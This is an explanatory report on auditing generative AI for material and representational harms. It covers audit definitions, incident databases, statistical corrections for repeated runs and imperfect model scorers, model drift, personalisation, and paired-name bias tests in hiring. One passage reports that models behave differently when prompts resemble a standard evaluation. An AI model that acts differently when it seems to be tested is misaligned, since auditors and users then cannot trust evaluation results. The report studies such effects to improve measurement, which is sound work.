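# Algorithmic auditing and the material harms of generative AI

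## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as a material harm?

An algorithmic audit assesses an automated system against stated expectations, so that someone is held accountable for what it does. The system might be a formula that ranks job applicants, a score that judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or, increasingly, generative AI software such as ChatGPT, which produces text, images or speech on request. Journalists, academics, regulators, campaign groups, consultancies and the developers themselves all conduct audits. Many audits show that a system produces bad output, but far fewer show that a person lost something as a result. Much of the disagreement about the harms of generative AI comes from treating evidence of bad output as evidence of loss.

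*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of an audit that other researchers have since used, with four conditions. The assessor must be separate from the team that built the system, but can work for the same company. The audit must have a named, concrete target or a realistic stand-in, such as an open-source model that resembles a commercial product. The assessor must measure that target against stated expectations, which can be as exact as a legal threshold or as loose as a list of principles. Finally, the purpose must be accountability. Under this definition, a paper that compares fairness formulas on a toy model built by its author is not an audit.

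*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) explains that last condition: a forum, such as a regulator, can ask for information, discuss it with the people responsible and impose a sanction. In Kun's view, there is no accountability without the sanction. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can follow the rules and still fall short of this. It examines five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could pass as compliant with the official standard, but none set limits on the software's use based on the errors it found. Critics call this kind of audit "audit washing" because it gives a weak system undeserved credibility.

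### From housing tests to chatbots

Algorithmic auditing grew out of research on racial discrimination in the United States and owes little to accounting. According to Vecchione, Barocas and Levy's *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), civic groups in the 1940s and 1950s worked with researchers to survey discrimination in their own communities. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, and they needed facts to persuade people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests in which people who differed only in race posed as buyers or tenants looking for homes. Later researchers used written job applications. In the best-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four CVs in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, varying the signals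 of race. The CVs that signalled a Black applicant got far fewer callbacks.

The paired design is persuasive because it varies only one trait, but it captures only part of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 job-discrimination audits. Only 13 measured whether anyone got a job offer, and the rest used callbacks as a proxy.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines owned and that travel agents used for many airlines' flights. American learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and it biased the ranking towards its own flights. A housing test in the 1970s was meant to show how landlords in general behaved, whereas an audit of a search engine examines one company. Sandvig and colleagues thought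 this made platform audits closer to investigative reporting, and they expected organised opposition from the companies audited.

Software audits had already begun. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that Google advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. The Penn HCI group at the University of Pennsylvania still teaches this result as a starting point. Audits of generative systems followed within a few years. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and some dealt with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT.

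### What an audit is not, and who does one

People now use "audit" loosely for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, so it helps to distinguish audits from related methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes an impact assessment as a largely qualitative study of how a system affects people in the setting where they encounter it. An auditor may use any of these methods. A benchmark score becomes part of an audit when someone uses it to check a named product against a stated expectation and a specific party has to respond to the result.

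Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw the line differently in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors of the most capable systems to have deep access to non-public information, such as training processes and staff interviews. They also observe that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products, so the kind of audit they propose mostly does not exist yet. Researchers also have not settled whether audits or impact assessments give better oversight.

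*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts audits by the auditor's tie to the company:

- **First-party:** the company's own staff do the work. Amazon abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a story that made headlines in 2018. Staff auditors can see a great deal, but the public rarely sees their results.
- **Second-party:** a contractor does it. The researchers Wilson and Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, under a contract with the firm.
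- **Third-party:** an outsider with no contract does it. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a risk score that courts used and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

The term "internal" can mislead, because Birhane and colleagues apply it to any auditor with a contract, including the "independent auditors" whom the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire. How far a contract compromises an auditor's independence is a separate dispute.

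### Two kinds of harm, and a disputed border

A material harm is a person's concrete loss of life, health, income, work, services, liberty or control over their own image. *Who Audits the Auditors?* lists examples from older automated systems, such as wrongly denied welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages, and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. The nearest term in the research literature is "allocative harm", which *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides into lost opportunities and lost money. Material harm is broader because it also covers harms unrelated to how a system allocates resources, such as a physical injury or a fake nude photograph.

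A representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, whether or not a concrete loss follows. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for using "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the effects. It separates the two using speech act theory, in which "Can you pass the salt?" is an act (a request) and the arrival of the salt is its effect. Likewise, a chatbot's stereotyping sentence is an act, and the harm is its effect in the world. But the paper counts the reinforcement of an unjust social hierarchy as an effect that occurs as soon as the system produces the sentence, so harm can exist even if nobody loses a job or feels insulted. Someone who reserves the word for losses to identifiable people will reject this view, and further testing of the chatbot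 will not settle the disagreement.

Representational and material harms are also hard to separate because one can lead to the other. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) discusses systems that associate leadership and prestigious professions mainly with men. Women become less visible in those roles, which is a representational harm, and the same bias can contribute to unfair hiring, which causes some people to lose income. This link is plausible, but a researcher would have to examine what recruiters did to establish it, because generated pictures alone are not enough.

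Published measures are little help in distinguishing representational harms from allocative ones. When Rismani and colleagues sorted existing measures by type of harm, they found similar comparisons between groups under several headings and had to rely on how each original paper framed its work. A gap in error rates could count as a representational harm in one paper and an allocative harm in another.

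The losses that count are those of all affected people, meaning everyone who bears a system's effects: its users, the people it depicts, the people about whom others make decisions with its help, the workers who build it and the neighbours of its data centres. Many of them never use it. Marsh's essay for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, gives an example from each end of the production chain. In Kenya, workers at an outsourcing company labelled harmful material, some of it extremely violent, for between $1.30 and $2 an hour so that chatbots could be trained to avoid it. At the other end, women from Taylor Swift to school pupils have been depicted in sexualised fake images. An auditor who only questions a finished chatbot will miss both groups.

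### From a bad answer to an injured person

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, exposure and injury, and these terms also apply to generative AI. The hazard is the harmful output, exposure is a person's contact with it, and injury is the resulting loss.

Suppose a tenant loses her housing benefit and asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. The chatbot says sixty days, but the real limit is thirty. The wrong answer is the hazard, and the tenant is exposed to it when she reads it. She is injured if she files on day forty-five, the office turns her away and she goes without the money. But she might instead have checked the letter from the office and filed in time, or she might have missed the deadline even without the chatbot.

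An auditor can establish the hazard without fieldwork, by asking the chatbot the same question many times and counting the wrong answers. To establish exposure, the auditor needs data on use, from company logs, surveys or volunteers who share their conversations. Showing injury requires evidence about the tenant herself, such as the benefit office's records, an interview or a court file. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that she would have appealed in time if the chatbot had not misled her.

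Researchers have focused mostly on the first of these. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers that claimed to test AI systems against ethical principles. More than half of the measures looked at the model itself, and about a quarter at how users interact with its output. None of the papers traced a measurement of a component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users experienced. Only 27 percent of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result. Most of the papers predate the surge of work on chatbots, so the gap between measurements and harms may have narrowed since.

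### Why incident counts are not rates

Researchers looking for evidence of injury often use incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms drawn mainly from the news. Two especially well-known ones are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD monitor collects news articles automatically and uses language models to sort them. When *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that had not yet led to harm. An entry does not prove that anyone was hurt, since the AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event".

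Totals like these keep rising. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). A total can rise because systems do more harm per use, because more people use them, or because reporters take more interest, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Calculating a rate of harm would require a figure for how many people or conversations were at risk, which the databases do not contain.

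The count of harms is also unreliable, because a harm is recorded only if someone notices it, blames an AI system for it, writes it down and makes it public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases hold only what people have reported publicly or volunteered. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on the media favours large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a newsworthy event. None of the 1,331 child-related incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) includes a child's own account.

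Incident databases can also overcount. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Their search of the AI Incident Database found only 12 matches for the same year, but these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few entries summarised whole populations of users.

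Using OpenAI's published figures, web-traffic data and some bold assumptions, the same researchers then estimated that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of them in the first year and 4 million in the second. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds while their share of such conversations fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent, so readers need both figures to judge the trend.

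The absolute numbers deserve little trust. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, and the estimate extends them to every such conversation on every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues also count a bad reply in a real conversation as harm here, but such a reply is exposure to a hazard. The calculation doesn't show how many of those users went on to hurt themselves.

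### What generative systems change

ProPublica's auditors examined one score with one purpose, but a chatbot's answers are open-ended, and a single paragraph can be wrong, insulting and dangerous at once. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) describes the possible harms and benefits as "endless", with no agreed list of either. So the auditor has to decide what a bad answer is, and how bad it must be to matter, before counting anything.

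Answers also vary between runs, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random. The tenant with the appeal might get the right deadline on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. A screenshot of the wrong answer shows that the error can happen, but not how often, so auditors repeat their questions and have to consider sampling.

One model also serves many purposes. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information. About 72 percent of those people had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and only 15 percent had used a tool from a healthcare provider. Good results on writing business letters don't show that a model is reliable on questions about medicines. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing the developer of the underlying model, accept that somebody still has to assess how the model behaves in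 each high-risk setting.

The system also keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading "within days or weeks", since companies adjust the model and the software around it. In the self-harm estimates, ChatGPT's rate of bad responses was about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. An audit from that July would have been out of date by the autumn. OpenAI had at least published figures on those changes. Companies make many other updates without announcing them, so an outsider who repeats a test and gets a better score cannot easily tell whether the system improved or the result was due to chance.

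## How does an auditor turn a suspected harm into a number?

An auditor who suspects that a chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for a housing benefit appeal can measure the percentage of its answers that are wrong. The auditor first has to decide who bears the harm, which system to test, what counts as a bad answer, what to ask and how often, and who scores the answers. Two careful auditors can make different choices and publish different percentages for the same chatbot.

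### Naming the harm, the system and the bad answer

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends identifying the people a system might hurt and working out how that would happen, auditing one use at a time and starting where the stakes are highest. Working out the harm first changes what the auditor counts. If the system gives the tenant a deadline that is too late, she can lose her benefit, but if it gives her one that is too early, she only has to hurry. A simple count of wrong answers would weight both errors equally.

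The auditor then chooses whether to test the bare model through the programming interface (API) that developers use, the consumer product with its memory and web search, or one deployment, such as a chatbot on a benefit office's website. An auditor can easily test the wrong one by accident. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search to recommend an estate agent, a car seller or an insurance broker, and counted how often they named a person. The first 600 calls to OpenAI's model went through an interface that did not support web search for that model and gave no warning. Żatuchin noticed and repeated all 600. Otherwise the study would have compared three systems that searched the web with one that answered from its training data.

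The auditor then needs a definition that someone can use for scoring. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a method from political science that separates the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it (such as scoring guidelines) and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The broad idea covers every group and every sense of "demean". They narrow it by picking particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research on language to identify patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur. They decide who does the counting and write the guidelines only after settling this definition.

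According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a tool for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and they may have disagreed with one another.

People who can't read code can also object to a written definition. Someone with a disability might point out that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". In the tenant's case, a first definition might count any answer that gives a time limit longer than the legal one. A welfare adviser could then ask whether to count answers that give the wrong limit but tell the tenant to check her letter.

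### Choosing the questions

The auditor's questions are a sample, and the result applies only to the population they came from. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) wanted questions like the ones people really ask about health and money. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to identify requests for advice and draft general questions from them, and chose the final set by hand. They acknowledge that the models may have introduced their own biases into the questions.

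Bias tests that use contrived scenarios can mislead auditors. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared these common "trick tests" with similar measurements in realistic tasks. Using trick-test scores to choose the least biased model for a realistic task worked no better than chance. Bias in one realistic task was also largely uncorrelated with bias in another, which supports auditing each use separately.

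Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used "he" less and the neutral "they" more when prompts resembled a standard evaluation. It recommends varying the prompts and reporting how much the results change. However, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the different wordings must measure the same thing, so the task, answer format and scoring must stay fixed. Paired prompts, which test for discrimination as the CV studies did, need their own statistical test.

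### Why 1,000 answers can be worth 149

Suppose an auditor has 50 questions about benefit appeals and asks each one 20 times because answers vary between runs. Half of the 1,000 answers are wrong. For 1,000 independent answers, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

These answers aren't independent, however. The chatbot will get some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so the twentieth answer to a question adds little to the first nineteen. Statisticians express this similarity as an intraclass correlation. It is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they always agree. The correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work on surveys by Leslie Kish, is called the design effect:

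design effect = 1 + (runs per question − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 6.7). The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 8.

More runs barely help, while more questions help a lot. The same formula gives the following results, again for a correlation of 0.3 and an error rate of 50 percent:

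| Questions × runs | Total answers | Worth in independent answers | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 8.0 |
| 50 × 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 7.7 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 |

Repeat runs can still show whether the chatbot answers a particular question inconsistently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a hypothetical test whose questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Compared with a single run, running every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third and running every question six times reduces it by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

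The correlation of 0.3 is invented but realistic. Żatuchin's study had almost the same design, with 120 prompts and 20 answers to each (five from each of four models). Its correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports much higher correlations, between 0.59 and 0.95, on a programming benchmark, where reruns add very little. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

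*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the effective sample size is an approximation. Auditors also have to specify what their rate measures, such as the share of prompts or the share of responses. Anthropic ran its model Claude 2 five times on each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Those figures put the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But users receive responses, and the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from these figures because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

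### Correcting for a scorer that makes mistakes

Someone then has to score the answers. Experts and members of the affected group have knowledge that crowdworkers lack, but they cost more, and reading thousands of answers takes time. Many auditors therefore use a second language model as the scorer. It misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones, and the auditor can measure both kinds of mistake by having people label some of the same answers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag.

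Take a scorer for which both are 0.9, and 2,000 answers of which 250 are harmful. The scorer flags 225 of the harmful answers, but also 175 of the 1,750 harmless ones. That makes 400 flags, an observed rate of 20 percent, when the true rate is 12.5 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

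true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5 percent.

The error is worst for rare harms. This scorer would flag 10 percent of answers even if none were harmful, so an observed rate of 10 percent is consistent with no harm. If a dangerous answer appeared once in a thousand conversations, nearly every flag would be a false alarm, and people would have to read the flagged answers themselves.

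The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95 percent interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, no matter how many the model scores. In the tenant audit, suppose the scorer flags 20 percent of the 1,000 answers and the auditor has checked it against 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. An auditor who ignored the scorer's errors would report 20 percent, plus or minus 2.5 points. With both corrections, Lee and colleagues' formula gives roughly 12.5 percent, plus or minus 10 points.

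Asking the same model to score each answer again doesn't solve this, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. On one benchmark, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, which is reasonable when judging whether a legal deadline is correct but less so when judging whether a remark is insulting. Only the user can make some judgements. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges tried to predict whether users would be satisfied with personalised research reports, and none did better than always guessing the most common answer.

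### Does the score measure the harm?

A precise, corrected number can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the match between a score and what it is supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to examine it, and the simplest is to check whether the definition and the scores look reasonable to other people. To examine content validity, an auditor also checks whether the definition covers the important parts of the idea and whether the scoring follows the definition. The missing word "inspirational" is a failure of content validity.

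Other checks compare the score with outside evidence. It should agree with established measures of the same concept, which is called convergent validity. Bias tests do poorly on this check. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked the same models with several widely used methods and got different rankings. The score should also differ from measures of other concepts, so a measure of demeaning text shouldn't simply pick up hostility. It should fit what people already know, for instance that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, and it should predict related events outside the test.

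A measure of material harm should, above all, predict that harm. If a chatbot's error rate on appeal deadlines is a good measure of harm to tenants, then offices whose tenants rely on a chatbot with more errors should see more late appeals. Until the auditor checks this against the offices' records, the error rate shows only that tenants could be harmed.

The last of the seven concerns the consequences of measuring. A company that uses a score for demeaning text to suppress such text might also block replies to people who ask for advice about abuse they have suffered.

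Wallach and colleagues offer a framework and worked examples, but they do not show that audits built this way predict harm better. They concede that getting the field to adopt the framework would take a lot of work. Writing down the definition before building the test takes little effort, though, and it is the step that lets outsiders see what a percentage refers to.

### How an audit expires

Even a valid result describes the system only on the day of the test. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit of a commercial language model stays accurate that long.

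Facchini built a venture-capital screening task in which a model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, decided whether to invest and named an amount in euros. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run tested 216 profiles 25 times each. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. The main effect was that models offered more money to graduates of elite universities. Facchini doesn't call this difference unfair, and chose it because it was large enough to follow over time.

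By the second round, providers had retired two of the four models from the first round and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Its premium for elite graduates had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its premium for French names over white American ones from 0.30 to zero. Five weeks later the elite premium was 0.38, so it had not been fluctuating from week to week.

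Clustering is a problem here too. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if every call counts separately, but the profiles used only 36 names. When Facchini grouped the calls by name, no single change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A joint test still showed that the nine measured effects, taken together, had changed (p = 0.005). The first round did not record which model had answered, so the cause is unknown. This is fair evidence that something changed behind the same model name, but it is weaker than 10,800 calls might suggest.

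Facchini also compared the four original models with their successors. On the original pitch, every model favoured elite graduates in every round. In a further test with six different pitches, the premium was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from one OpenAI model. The size and form of the bias changed between models. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk. Three of the four comparisons, including DeepSeek's, set a 2025 measurement against a 2026 one, so they cannot separate the effect of changing the model from that of other changes over the year.

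Facchini then read the providers' documentation and contracts. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months when their stated policy was six. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, which someone looking only at the model's answers would not see.

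From this Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to a whole class of models and persists, while the evidence belongs to one model on one date. One proposed remedy is to audit successive models as a class. Another is to make providers give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable and state in every response which version produced it. A change by the provider, and not just the calendar, would then trigger a new audit. Organisations that use the models should:

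- choose a fixed version and record which model answered each request;
- treat a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason to test again;
- check the decision as well as the amount;
- keep the exact prompts and scoring rules.

Auditing the class would show a regulator the direction of the bias, but enforcing a numerical threshold also requires knowing its size in the model now in use. Version records help, but they can't catch every change. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the recorded model name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model only once and can't tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. The study also covers only one invented task, and Facchini worked out most of the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Still, the advice to date every result and retest after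 a change doesn't depend on the theory.

### Harms that arise only in personalised use

Two people can also get different answers from the same product on the same day, because chatbots increasingly remember their users. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the same models through the API, which has no memory of a user. On a prompt for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the API answers and 35 percent of the answers users received. Users received more varied answers than the API gave on all nine recommendation questions. On one multiple-choice medical question, all four options appeared among the answers users received.

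Memory may not explain the whole difference, since a consumer app can differ from the API in other ways. The researchers also deliberately picked benchmark questions on which answers already varied, and varied answers aren't harmful in themselves. But an auditor who tests only the API may never see the answer that misleads the tenant.

The same answer can also be safe for one reader and risky for another. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model rate the safety of health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the scorer had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbots could adapt their advice, but this did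 not fully close the gap. They did not formally check the scorer against human raters, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that personalized generative AI undermines three assumptions behind most audits. The position paper presents no new data and deals with "experiential harms", which users can recognise and report feeling bad about. The first assumption is that an auditor can specify harm outside real use, but some harms build up over many conversations. The second is that members of a group experience harm alike, but two people of the same background can read the same reply in opposite ways. The third is that harm stays the same over time. In Cha's example, someone at first enjoys food suggestions from their own culture and later sees them as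 stereotyping.

Cha objects to letting the chatbot learn what each user finds harmful, because this puts more work on people whose views differ from the system's defaults, which tend to reflect Western, educated and wealthy users. They would have to correct the chatbot repeatedly, with no assurance that it changes anything. They would also reveal more about themselves, and the system could infer their identity from their complaints. To avoid the majority's defaults, they would have to accept personalisation and risk being stereotyped. Cha cites earlier research in which a GPT model recommended *Black Panther* more often to users with names associated with Black people.

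Cha proposes building the audit into the conversation. Users could mark a reply as harmful and, if they wished, explain why, and the system would adjust later replies accordingly. So that users don't have to explain every harm themselves, they could also adopt, edit or reject descriptions written by people in similar positions. The system would keep disagreements within a group visible, and users could change their minds or turn personalisation off. Cha accepts that people may not trust a company with such reports, that the company could ignore them and that others could misuse them. Shifting and conflicting definitions also make it harder to measure harm or hold anyone responsible.

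That last concession is serious because an audit needs a stated expectation that a company can fail to meet. If each user sets their own, an auditor can't easily compare two products or show that one got worse. This problem is greatest for representational harms. A missed appeal deadline costs the tenant the same money however she feels about the reply, so Cha's first point, that the auditor has to test the chatbot as people actually use it, matters most for material harms.

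Wang and colleagues suggest measuring suspected harms with simulated users, each with an invented profile or a borrowed chat history. They ask companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic profiles to make the simulations realistic. In their own tests, models that received a written user profile tended to give even more varied recommendations than real users got. Auditors would therefore need data from real accounts to calibrate the simulations before estimating how often harmful answers reach real users.

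## Who loses when generative AI is used in hiring, health care and public services?

When a recruiter, care manager or city office relies on generative AI, the person harmed by a bad answer is often someone who never saw it. Auditors look for such harm mainly by comparing responses to paired prompts that differ only in a trait such as race or sex. The newest audits of hiring and medical advice mostly find small gaps between groups, no gaps, or gaps that run opposite to familiar human biases, though older models and some wordings produce larger gaps. These audits use invented or edited records, so they can't show that a real person lost a job or a treatment. The strongest evidence on real applicants comes from a screening tool that isn't generative.

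### How the paired-prompt test works

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except that one name suggests group A and the other group B. A screening system reads every copy separately and returns a yes or a no. It picks 480 of the A copies and 450 of the B copies. Sorted by pair, the results look like this:

| | B copy picked | B copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
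| **A copy picked** | 390 | 90 |
| **A copy rejected** | 60 | 460 |

The 850 pairs in which both copies got the same answer say nothing about a difference between the groups. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the other 150. If the names made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and the statistic measures how far they depart from that:

(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6

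If the names didn't matter, chance would produce a value of 6 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 5.6 here.) An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 480 with 450 as two separate groups of 1,000 would miss the difference, because the variation between strong and weak CVs would obscure it.

The gap is therefore probably real, but it is not large by the usual US standard. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators look for discrimination when a group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group. Here the ratio is 450/480, or 0.94. The system would fail the test only if it picked fewer than 384 of the B copies.

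The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. The gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV experiment was also about 3 percentage points, but employers called back so few applicants that CVs with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks, a ratio of 0.67.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* argues that when a model gives different diagnoses for two texts that differ in one trait, the changed trait caused the difference, though the test can't reveal why. That holds only if the model would give the same text the same answer twice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite tests of six models in which repeating the prompt changed between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of clinical decisions, which they call the noise floor.

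McNemar's test accounts for such noise, since random changes should favour each group about equally. The "flip rate", the share of pairs with different answers, does not account for it. In the invented example the flip rate is 15 percent, but only the imbalance between 90 and 60 is evidence of bias.

### Hiring: small gaps, and some in the other direction

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. The callback gap in hiring was 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

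Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings, because a null result means little if the test couldn't have found a bias. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.1 or less. Their audit is therefore good evidence against large name effects in these five models, but weaker evidence against small ones.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) got a similar result in *Can AI Judge You?*, using four models, 210 CVs and 14 jobs. They found little or no bias linked to names that signal race or ethnicity, or to Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes. Earlier evidence from India is mixed. Roy and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which swapping names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

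Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

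The male and female CVs differed in wording as well as in name. The men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, Keita and colleagues varied gender markers and wording separately. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly in four of eight combinations, while the "male" wording raised it in all eight. Much of the gap therefore comes from how a CV describes someone, which an audit that changed only names would miss. An employer who based offers on these estimates could pay women less, but the experiment did not involve actual job offers.

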